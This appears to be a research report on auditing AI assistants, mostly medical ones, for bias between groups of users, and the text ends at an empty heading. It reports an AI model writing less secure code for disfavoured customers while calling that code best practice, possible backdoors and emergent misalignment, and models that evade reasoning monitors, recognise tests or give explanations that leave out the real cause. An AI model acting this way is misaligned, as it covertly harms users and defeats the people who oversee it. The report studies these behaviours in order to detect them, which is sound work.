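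These checks don't fully separate the effect of voice from other differences between the retellings. The retelling model used a higher randomness setting for the patient voices than for the clinical one, and the patient versions are in the first person while the clinical version is in the third. Singh and colleagues therefore claim only that the models are sensitive to these particular retellings, not that voice alone causes the errors. The voices are also model-generated, so they may not match how such patients talk. The physicians found the cultural voice the least realistic, and it includes unlikely lines such as a shopkeeper saying that words "hide from my tongue like shy birds".

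Instructions closed little of the gap. Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed 14% of it, and also asking them to reason step by step removed 22%. It worked better to have the model first rewrite the patient's story as a clinical case, then answer from that case without seeing the original story. Across the 11 models that could do this reliably, the gap fell from 9.8 points to 4.7, and accuracy in the patient voices rose by 3.9 points. Part of the gain came from using the exam's own wording of the question in the second step.

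Extracting the facts into a fixed form narrowed the gap just as much, but made the models less accurate in every voice. However, about a third of the prose rewrites made from patient voices included a numerical age that the story hadn't given, and half of these invented ages were off by at least eight years. An assistant that used prose rewrites would need to keep the patient's own words available for checking.

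### Voice

A model that hears the caller has more information about who is asking. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues tested eight speech models in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026). On average, the models correctly classified 95% of female speakers and 83% of male speakers. Age was harder to classify, and the share of elderly speakers recognised ranged from 0% to 96% across models. The researchers also had the models choose between responses that fitted a stereotype of the speaker and responses that went against it. The choices were similar when the models received a transcript instead of a recording, so most of the stereotyping seems to come from the underlying language model.

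A balanced result can mean that the model missed the cue. Voxtral recognised only 13% of elderly speakers and chose the stereotyped response for them 49% of the time. This rose to 76% when the prompt stated that the speaker was elderly. But a model can also recognise a cue without acting on it. Qwen3-Omni recognised 88% of elderly speakers and was still nearly balanced, choosing the stereotyped response 53% of the time, which rose to 85% when the prompt stated their age. These tests used synthetic voices and the responses weren't medical advice, but they suggest that a speech assistant could pass an audit that uses recordings and still treat older callers differently once their age was in its memory.

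### Different cues for the same group

These studies used different models and questions, so it is hard to tell which cue matters most. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of cue on the same questions. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The prompts asked for advice on health, salaries and the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The health questions described a symptom and asked whether to seek care.

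The cue was one of the following:

- a first name in a memory note, such as Tyrone
- a translation of the question into African American English
- an earlier conversation with a Black or white user
- a memory note stating the user's race, gender or both

For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions. Two cues that raise the same answers and lower the same answers have a correlation close to 1. Different kinds of cue for the same racial group had an average correlation of about 0.66, compared with about 0.98 for the same kind of cue between Black and white users. So a Black-sounding name shifted the answers in nearly the same pattern as a white-sounding name, and in a rather different pattern from a question in African American English. Dialect had the lowest average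 correlation with the other cues, at 0.49.

The models could treat Black and white users differently and still produce a correlation of 0.98. If every answer were 5 points lower for Black users, for example, the two patterns would still correlate perfectly. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes, and found that the choice of cue affected both the size and the direction of the gap. On health questions, GPT-5.2 recommended care to Black users from 0.7% less often to 7.7% more often than to white users, depending on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, and the difference between those gaps was statistically significant. Gender gaps also met both conditions in eight of the nine combinations.

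A study that used only one cue would have found a different direction for the racial gap than most of the other cues gave 32% of the time, and for the gender gap 23% of the time. The majority result may be wrong, though, because three of the sets of cues were lists of names, which gives names a lot of weight in that result. Most of the health gaps were also only a few percent, and small gaps change direction more easily than large ones.

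Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. When a note stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 guessed correctly more than 99% of the time. They guessed "Black" from dialect alone for 15% and 10% of prompts, respectively, and from earlier conversations for less than 2%. OLMo never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect caused larger racial gaps in its advice than in Llama's or GPT-5.2's.

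OLMo was probably reacting to the wording itself. A prompt's readability helped predict the answers for every model and subject, even after the researchers accounted for race. A model may have inferred more than its stated guess shows, and checking would require examining its internal computations. The dialect comparison is also slightly uneven, because standard English doesn't mark a user as white the way some names do.

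### Proxies and the choice of cues for an audit

A model can therefore treat a group worse without representing the group at all. Suppose the assistant in the running example refers 90% of the callers who need urgent care if they write in an ordinary way, but only 70% if they write in a certain style. In G, 40% of people write in that style, compared with 2% of everyone else. The assistant then refers 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70, or 82%, of the callers in G who need urgent care, and 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 70, or 89.6%, of the others who need it. These are almost exactly the rates in the running example.

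Among 1,000 callers who need urgent care, 20 of the 50 in G use the style, as do 19 of the 950 outside G. So nearly half of the callers who face the lower referral rate (19 of 39) are outside G. The other 30 callers in G are as likely to be referred as anyone else who doesn't use the style.

The result of an audit would depend on which cue the auditor changed. If the auditor swapped names, or stated that the caller belonged to G, the answers would not change and the assistant would pass. If the auditor rewrote the messages in the style, the referral rate would drop by 20 percentage points. That is far more than the gap between the groups, which also depends on how common the style is in each group. The auditor would need those shares to calculate the gap, which is (0.40 − 0.02) × 20 = 7.6 points. If an assistant reacted only to a note in its memory, rewriting the messages would reveal nothing,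 and the auditor would need a test that changed the note.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several kinds of cue that real users send and reporting the results for each separately. They also recommend checking how strongly each cue signals the group and what else it changes. For a text-based medical assistant, language, dialect and phrasing seem the best cues to start with, because they are present in every message. Memory and earlier conversations come next if the product uses them. Names matter mainly when the assistant can see them.

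Realistic cues are harder to interpret because they change more of the prompt. A stated label changes little else, but few callers would write one. Using a more natural cue, such as an earlier conversation, also changes the prompt's length, subject and mood. If a dialect lowers the referral rate, the assistant might be reacting to race, informality or unfamiliar grammar. An auditor could also test messages that are just as informal but have no link to G. If those lower the rate by the same amount, informality is the more likely cause.

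## How could such behaviour get into a released model, and has it happened?

A cue lowers the quality of advice only if something in the model's training or instructions has linked it to worse answers. Such a link can form unintentionally, which is the most likely explanation for most of the gaps described so far. No released medical assistant is known to have been deliberately built to give one group worse advice. The closest known case involves code. The American security firm CrowdStrike, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), reported that a Chinese model wrote less secure programs when its instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. People still disagree about whether this was intentional.

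### Medicine that already treats groups unequally

A language model learns by predicting text, so it picks up the practices in that text, including outdated ones. Until 2021, American laboratories widely used a formula that estimated kidney function and multiplied the score by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. Patients in the United States can join the kidney transplant waiting list once their score falls to 20. If a white patient scored 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test would score 21 and not qualify. Kidney specialists recommended a formula without race in 2021, but the older textbooks and papers still circulate. A model trained on them could tell a Black patient that her kidneys work better than they do.

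Patient records can cause a similar problem. Suppose a company fine-tunes the assistant in the running example on the decisions of real triage nurses, who referred 82% of the patients in G who needed urgent care and 90% of the other patients who needed it. A model that copied the nurses perfectly would reproduce this gap. This could happen without the company or the nurses knowing that the gap existed.

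### Ratings from people who can't check the answer

Companies also train assistants on human ratings. People pick the better of two answers to the same question, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the one they picked. This method rewards whatever the raters prefer, which is the correct answer only if they can recognise it. In 2022, Perez and colleagues suggested that this could explain why models gave weaker answers to less educated users. Raters who can't check an answer may prefer one that sounds right or matches what they already believe.

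For this to harm one group in particular, the ratings have to vary with the cue. Suppose callers rate the answers they receive, choosing between a correct one that sends them to hospital and a soothing one that tells them to rest. Callers with some medical knowledge prefer the correct answer 80% of the time, and callers without any prefer it 45% of the time. If the two groups also write differently, training will push the model towards "hospital" for one style and "rest" for the other, even though everyone rated honestly. Professional raters who judged everybody's conversations would be less likely to cause this, because their mistakes would affect all callers.

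The explanation is still a guess. It fits questions about popular misconceptions, where an uninformed rater might well choose the wrong answer. It fits the mocking refusals in the MIT study less well, since few people would give a high rating to an answer that insulted them.

### Side effects of other training

Training a model for one purpose can change its behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. In an extreme form of this, called *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to ordinary questions.

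A health company could cause a milder side effect by training its assistant to discourage needless hospital visits. If most of the people in the training examples sound anxious, the assistant may learn to take anxious messages less seriously in general. If people in G tend to describe their symptoms more emotionally, the assistant would then be more likely to tell them to stay at home, even though nobody at the company had thought about G.

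### Deliberate acts

Someone could also cause this behaviour on purpose. The developer controls every stage of training, and an employee with the right access might act without the company's knowledge. A firm that supplies training examples can influence what the model learns, even if it never has access to the model. The company that runs the finished assistant can change its behaviour through the system prompt, without any training. An investigator who obtained that prompt could read the instruction, but there is no such document if the behaviour was trained into the model's weights.

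Researchers have trained text models to treat users differently by group in order to study this behaviour. In one small experiment, a researcher asked versions of Qwen2.5-14B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, the same questions in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. An AI judge scored how well-intentioned and harmless the answers were. The original model's scores were nearly identical in the two dialects. A version trained to be biased scored clearly lower in African American Vernacular English on every question, though it also gave some bad answers in standard English.

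The researcher also tested a third version, which other people had made harmful without regard to dialect. On most questions it gave better answers in African American Vernacular English. So a gap between dialects can appear even when nobody intended one, and it may not favour the expected dialect.

The experiment shows little more than that dialect alone can switch a model's behaviour. It tested one model family on a small number of questions, most of which weren't medical, and another AI model scored the answers. The original model's even scores don't mean that its medical advice is equally accurate in both dialects, because a harmless-sounding answer can still be wrong.

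### What CrowdStrike found

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and let anyone download it. CrowdStrike's findings about R1 came out in two rounds, which news reports often blend together.

The *Washington Post* published the first round of results in September 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8% of the programs that DeepSeek wrote for industrial control systems, which run machinery in places like power plants, contained flaws, compared with 42.1% when the customer was the Islamic State. DeepSeek refused 61% of the requests for the Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong. Its code for Tibet and Taiwan was also weaker, but not as weak as its code for the Islamic State.

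A model's refusal to help Falun Gong is more informative than a refusal to help a terrorist group, which many people would want. This is because Falun Gong is legal in the West, and The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* notes that Western models answer requests related to it.

In November 2025 CrowdStrike published its own account. It tested the downloaded model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add. It ran the same 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, one of which described the model as writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each combination ran five times, giving 30,250 answers per model, and an AI judge rated the security of every program from 1 to 5.

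With nothing added to the system prompt, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, which was a good result for the time. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives rates of 16% and 51% for the two Western models in the comparison. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of about 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

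In one test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for code to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure program when the prompt didn't specify who it was for. When the prompt specified a financial institution in Tibet, R1 left secret values in the code, handled customers' data insecurely and didn't produce valid PHP, the requested language. It also told the user that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anybody could open the administrator's page and see users' data. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website, the flaws were much less severe.

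In the November account, R1 also refused 45% of requests to write programs for Falun Gong. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and in many of these cases it drafted a detailed plan for the program, then replied only that it couldn't assist. A user who gets a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but the Tibetan bank's programmer had a confident answer and no obvious reason to distrust it. A caller who received worse medical advice would be in the same position.

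### How strong the evidence is

The Tibetan figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Fifty tasks run five times make 250 answers per system prompt, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the baseline rate. If none of the roughly 120 added descriptions had any effect, one or two of them would still show a rise that large by chance. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. That would be better evidence, but the firm doesn't give the rates. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking results, and assumes that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan customers were lower.

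The 19% baseline covers programs with no stated customer, but industrial control systems had a rate of 22.8% in the September results even with no group mentioned. If the two rounds used the same test, the word "Tibet" added only 4.4 percentage points, and the rest of the rise came from the type of system.

The AI judge agreed with a human expert on 91% of 85 programs. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a gap between groups rather than create one. But the programs sometimes contained the group's name, and the judge could have produced a gap by reacting to the name. CrowdStrike doesn't mention hiding the names from the judge.

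At least one attempt to repeat the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher gersonkroiz describes testing two of the sensitive descriptions and a neutral one with a collaborator. They ran 20 tasks five times each and saw no noticeable difference. They also found none with simpler yes-or-no grading or on 282 tasks from an existing security test. R1 solved ordinary programming problems normally when the prompt described a Falun Gong company, and began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

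This failure doesn't refute CrowdStrike's result. With 100 answers per description, a test would miss a rise from 19% to 27.2% about seven times in ten. In the first attempt, the judge rated about 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable with the neutral description, which left little room for the rate to rise. The tasks may have been harder, or the judge stricter, than in CrowdStrike's test. gersonkroiz says that neither researcher had a background in security and that the original post left out many details.

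*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether describing a customer changes the code, using eight industries, including healthcare, defence and nuclear power. Six models, among them DeepSeek R1 and a version of Qwen3, produced usable programs. Security scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs written from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written from prompts with an industry setting, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes it seem less likely that just any customer description would have the effect seen with political ones, although the study didn't include political descriptions.

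The scanners flagged nothing in six of the nine types of task, but when Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked 90 programs from those six types by hand, 24 were vulnerable. The scanners could therefore have missed a small difference between customers, though the hand-checked programs showed no sign of one.

### Tests of later models

In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen ran a similar test on newer models, with system prompts worded almost exactly like CrowdStrike's. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that the amount of vulnerable code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the customer was an American government agency. The amount rose by 20% or less for two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, and did not change for Kimi K2.5, also Chinese. The one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote code that was 18% less vulnerable.

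These figures are based on less data than the size of the study suggests. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs, according to its technical appendix, but because of refusals it scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. That averages fewer than eight answers for each combination of the five models and 27 descriptions, though the firm repeated key tests up to 15 times. The appendix also says the Chinese models refused every China-related request in one set of tasks, but its chart of refusals on such tasks shows no rate above 80%.

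*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a later, stricter test of Qwen3-Coder. The company Hirundo had a compact version of the model build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer. Hirundo then ran each service and attacked it, so the result didn't depend on an AI judge's opinion. Services for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the chance that one user could see all the other users' stored data was 28% higher. Even when the model was told to write secure code, attacks were 27% more likely to succeed against the American contractor's services than against a neutral customer's.

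Hirundo's result points in the same direction as Booz Allen's, but the effect is far smaller. The two firms measured different things, and a program with twice as many flaws is not necessarily twice as likely to be attacked successfully. They also compared the American customer with different alternatives. Both firms have a commercial interest. Hirundo sells a way to remove the problem, and Booz Allen used its findings to call for a ban on Chinese models in American government work while advertising its own ability to test such models. An academic group without a commercial interest could settle the matter fairly cheaply, because anyone can download the model.

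### Accident, thin data or sabotage

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to explain the difference, but it offers a guess. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably trained its model to follow the Communist Party's line. R1 may have learned from this training to associate names like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association may have affected the code it writes. If so, the insecure code would be an unintended side effect of the training, which is a case of emergent misalignment.

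Some evidence supports the first part of this guess. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a study that ran R1 locally and found censorship in the model itself, not only in DeepSeek's product. It also cites a paper that found R1's reasoning contained sensitive facts missing from its final answers.

The best evidence for the rest comes from Hirundo. Luria reports that all three gaps in Qwen3-Coder disappeared after Hirundo removed the model's political training, and that the changed model built working programs as often as before on ten other tasks. This suggests that the political training caused the gaps, at least in that model. But the same procedure might also have removed a link that somebody had created on purpose, so we can't tell from this result what Alibaba intended. Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", and the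 word "backdoor" usually implies intent. CrowdStrike thought deliberate training unlikely, and Booz Allen wrote that it had no proof of intent and had not seen the models insert backdoors.

The Decoder raises a more mundane possibility, that the model may have had fewer high-quality programs to learn from for some places, such as Tibet. This can't easily explain why R1 refuses requests involving Falun Gong, but it might explain some of the difference in code quality. An auditor could check by naming places that are just as obscure but not politically sensitive. CrowdStrike's published list of places and groups doesn't include any. An audit of a medical assistant needs the same kind of control, because a name might change the answer simply by being rare.

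Others suspect sabotage. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from FDD, a national security research institute in Washington, states that the vulnerabilities appeared only after the model had finished reasoning, and presents this as a sign of bias rather than poor training data. But CrowdStrike's post describes that pattern for refusals, not for insecure code. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the *Washington Post* that people had worried about deliberately weakened code "largely without evidence", as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

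R1's behaviour seems more likely to have been accidental than deliberate. A saboteur would gain little from a model that still wrote acceptable code for Tibetan customers almost three-quarters of the time and drew attention by openly refusing nearly half of Falun Gong's requests. But a small increase in flaws is also harder to notice than a large one, so this argument isn't decisive. The model's output alone can't show whether the behaviour was deliberate, and DeepSeek had not responded to the findings when they were first reported.

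For companies that build on such models, inheriting the behaviour may matter more than whether anyone intended it. A model's weights are part of a product's supply chain, like a chip or a software library, so a hidden weakness in them can pass into every product that uses them. Luria cites figures that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, and were the starting point for 70% of newly fine-tuned models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed among its findings that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

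That risk also applies to models built outside China, and CrowdStrike expects that other models may react to their own trigger words. A health company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has usually not seen the text, ratings or political instructions that shaped it. The company could write a fair system prompt, collect good medical examples from every group and still release an assistant that gives some callers worse advice.

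## Why would ordinary testing miss it?

A company that had accidentally built such an assistant would probably test it before release, get good results and see no reason to look further. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring method, and the result is usually an average score.

### A small group in a large average

In the running example, where G makes up 5% of users, the overall referral rate for urgent callers is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 82%, or 89.6%. The gap therefore lowers the overall rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Even if the assistant missed every emergency in G, the overall rate would still be 85.5%.

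Benchmark scores often move by more than 0.4 points for reasons unrelated to patients. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested their company's medical system on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 queries from clinicians that OpenAI published with a checklist for grading each answer. They estimated the sampling error of their score at about 2.3 points. The score was 62.7 when one AI model graded the answers and 65.9 when another did.

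Developers seldom publish results more detailed than the average score. The health section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives overall scores on four versions of HealthBench and none by user group. OpenAI revised the model's scores 19 days later because it had misconfigured the test. It also adjusts scores for answer length. On HealthBench Professional, making every answer about 140 characters longer would lower a model's score by 0.4 points.

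Breaking the results down by group could still miss the gap if few cases come from G. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 urgent cases, 50 of them from G. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays by chance, is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 50), or 5.4 points, for the rate in G and 1 point for everyone else. The standard error of the difference is √(5.4² + 1²), or about 5.5 points, so the expected 8-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they call a difference real, so tests on this benchmark would miss the gap more often than they found it. An audit designed to find the gap would need many more cases from G.

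Chance can also create apparent gaps when groups are small. An early version of Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 74 on kidney questions and 24 on eye questions, a difference that no overall score would reveal. But there were only 525 questions across 28 specialties, an average of about 19 each, so chance could account for much of the difference.

### Patients who aren't in the test

Adding test cases doesn't help if none of them contains the cue that triggers the worse advice. Suppose the assistant gives worse advice only to users who write in a certain style. If a benchmark has no messages in that style, the assistant's score won't reflect the problem, whether the benchmark has a thousand questions or a million.

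HealthBench, the predecessor of HealthBench Professional, is closer than most benchmarks to what patients write. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 doctors with experience across 60 countries helped develop the benchmark's 5,000 conversations. HealthBench is organised by theme and by aspects of answer quality, rather than by who the user is. The survey also reports that models' worst-case scores on HealthBench were about a third lower than their averages, and that the models were still unreliable in emergencies.

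But HealthBench is going out of use for the best models. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where higher scores no longer mean much, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project to compare medical models, also dropped HealthBench because it no longer separated them well. The project screened 388 benchmarks, kept four and added its own private one. It classifies benchmarks by whose needs they represent. Four of the five are about the work of health professionals, one is about administration, and none is in the category "patients and the public". These choices make sense for ranking models, but they move testing further from the people a biased assistant would harm.

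Clinicians' questions leave out much of what could trigger the behaviour. In the study by Singh and colleagues, models made extra errors with the two patient voices, and a benchmark written only in a clinical voice would have missed those errors.

The software that runs a benchmark can also remove cues. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, the reference program for HealthBench Professional passes on only the user's last message, which drops earlier messages in 115 of the 525 cases. They found that restoring the full conversation raised their system's score by 5 to 6 points. They were interested in the lost medical context, but a user might also have mentioned her job or country in the earlier messages.

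*Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with and without such cues. Their median score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was above 80%. On a separate set of 415 cases, changing the patient's identity shifted 24.0% of the models' answers, and changing the patient's language or way of speaking shifted 23.9%. These rates are closer to a worst case than an average, because doctors had selected many of the cases as likely to expose bias, and an AI attacker read each model's first answer before choosing the change most likely to alter it. Still, the problem did not show up in the exam scores.

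A developer might try to fill the gaps with cases written by a model. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models write 36,000 cases of American patients with 18 diseases, then compared the patients with published statistics. For a typical disease, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. White, Hispanic and Asian patients were typically underrepresented. Even a very large benchmark made this way could have few Hispanic patients with the relevant disease.

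### What a reviewer would see

A reviewer who reads conversations instead of looking at scores would probably miss the gap too. Among 1,000 callers who need urgent care, the assistant misses 95 outside G and 9 in G. A reviewer who read 20 of these 104 conversations would expect to find about two callers from G, compared with one if there were no gap.

No single conversation would show whether the assistant treats G worse, either. If it missed callers in G at the same rate as it missed everyone else, it would still have missed 5 of the 50. It missed 9, so even if the reviewer knew about the gap, any one of those misses would be slightly more likely to be an ordinary mistake than a result of the gap. OpenAI describes a similar problem with monitoring AI agents, where "honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish" from deliberate misbehaviour if the monitor sees only what the agent did.

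The worse answer may also contain no false statement. A grader can check the claims an answer makes, but will notice a missing warning only if they know it should be there. On HealthBench Professional, an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available. If a checklist has ten items of equal weight and one is to send the patient to hospital today, an answer that misses only that item still gets 90%. Doctors can give a vital item more weight, but only if they think of it. If nobody wrote an item about the carbon dioxide reading in the asthma case, leaving it out would not lower the score. The length adjustment would even raise the score, by about 0.7 points if the answer dropped a 250-character warning.

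### 720 kinds of patient

The example so far has involved one group, but a model could respond to a combination of attributes. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, five age bands, four income levels and three types of insurance make 720 kinds of patient. A benchmark of 1,000 cases has an average of 1.4 cases for each kind, and including 50 of each would take 36,000 cases.

Suppose all 720 kinds of patient are equally common, and the assistant refers only 50% of urgent callers of one kind and 90% of the rest. The overall referral rate falls by less than 0.06 percentage points (40/720). Checking one attribute at a time barely helps. The rate for the affected callers' sex falls by about 0.1 points, and the rate for their ethnic group, where the effect is largest, falls by 0.3.

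Differences can also cancel out completely. The table shows referral rates for urgent callers in two ethnic groups, A and B, with equal numbers of men and women in each.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Group B | 82% | 98% | 90% |
| Both groups | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An auditor who compared men with women, and then A with B, would find no difference, but women in A and men in B are nine times as likely to be missed as the others (18% against 2%). The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem *fairness gerrymandering* in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a system accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women.

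Real results are less tidy, but averages over an attribute do hide large differences. In the study of eating disorders, the depression rate for white patients hid that men received all of those depression diagnoses.

Testing every combination would also produce false alarms. With enough cases to test all 720 kinds of patient at the usual 5% threshold, an auditor should expect about 36 false alarms even if the assistant treats everybody alike. Including broader groups, such as older women of any income, means each attribute can be either specified or left open, which makes 2,519 groups and about 126 expected false alarms. A stricter threshold would remove most of these, but the auditor would then need still more cases to detect a real gap. The five attributes might also be the wrong ones to test, since they don't include dialect or writing style.

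### Explanations that leave out the cue

If the assistant explains its advice, an auditor could look for the patient's group among its reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that this check can fail. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, changing one detail of an application at a time. When the decision changed, they checked whether the model's written reasoning had cited that detail.

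One of the details was a sentence about a loan applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped, even counting any remarks that religion was irrelevant. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only one of the applications.

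The models' explanations often mentioned what had influenced their answers. In the hiring test, explanations from six of the seven models mentioned the applicant's Spanish too often for it to count as a hidden factor. Only QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers while usually giving other reasons. So an explanation that mentions a group is useful evidence that the group influenced the answer, but the absence of a mention is weak evidence that it played no part.

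These weren't medical decisions, but the reasons Gemini gave in Wong's headache case also left out location, which Wong thinks explains the differences between languages. Asking a model about its biases is no more reliable, because it may deny a behaviour it has.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer may also become less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain evidence of misbehaviour, and that the model can do far more without writing any reasoning. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newer model's system card, OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The evidence on evasion by GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests that instructed it to evade the monitors, so it shows that the model can do this,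 not that it usually does. But a model might not need any written reasoning to treat a symptom as slightly more or less urgent.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*, and usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Partly for this reason, Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about the model in either direction. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2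 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

These counts miss any model that recognises a test without saying so in writing. They also include remarks that didn't affect what the model did. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor continue about 54,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, and the reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown awareness. So stated awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

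None of these findings is evidence of group bias. They come from tests of sabotage, deception, coding and the like, and a model can recognise every test it takes and still treat all patients alike. Test awareness would hide a gap only if the model recognised the test and gave the group better answers because of it.

That wouldn't require intent to deceive. Developers train models to be careful about prejudice, and this training may have the most effect on prompts that look like questions about prejudice, such as the side-by-side comparisons in the study of childhood obesity.

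## How does a paired-prompt audit work, and how many cases does it need?

A paired-prompt audit sends an assistant the same case twice, in separate conversations, and changes only the cue to the user's group. Because each conversation contains only one version, neither prompt looks much like a question about prejudice. Long before chatbots existed, social scientists developed this method to test whether employers discriminate.

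### From job applications to chatbots

Statistics on real applicants can't answer that question, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't. Some researchers instead sent pairs of trained actors, one white and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. But the actors in each pair differed in more than race, knew the purpose of the study and cost a lot. Researchers in Britain had avoided these problems since at least 1970 by sending written applications from invented people.

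The best-known study of this kind is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, randomly giving each a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the records, because many people didn't recognise them as such. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name increased callbacks by about as much as eight more years of experience.

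Bertrand and Mullainathan also counted the results ad by ad. Most ads received four résumés, two with white names and two with Black names. Employers treated the races equally in 1,166 of 1,323 ads, usually by calling nobody. In the other 157, they favoured the white names 111 times and the Black names 46 times. If race made no difference, the two numbers would be about equal, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million studies.

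Models are easier to test than employers because a model without memory can receive exactly the same text under two names. An employer would notice the repeated résumé, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer four different ones. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an early audit of ChatGPT, lists two further advantages of testing a model: one application can't influence the next, and the model shouldn't detect the experiment.

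Recent AI models can often recognize a paired-prompt comparison as a fairness test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five recent models ranked applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. The models described the request as a fairness test 89% of the time when the applicants were identical except for one detail, but only 2% of the time when the applicants also differed in quality. Auditors therefore have good reason to send the versions separately and mix them with ordinary questions.

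The method has also become much cheaper. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* collected about 37,000 short answers from commercial services for $14.68. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the method on applications for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 24,024 pairs of résumés, with some names taken from Bertrand and Mullainathan.

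### The procedure

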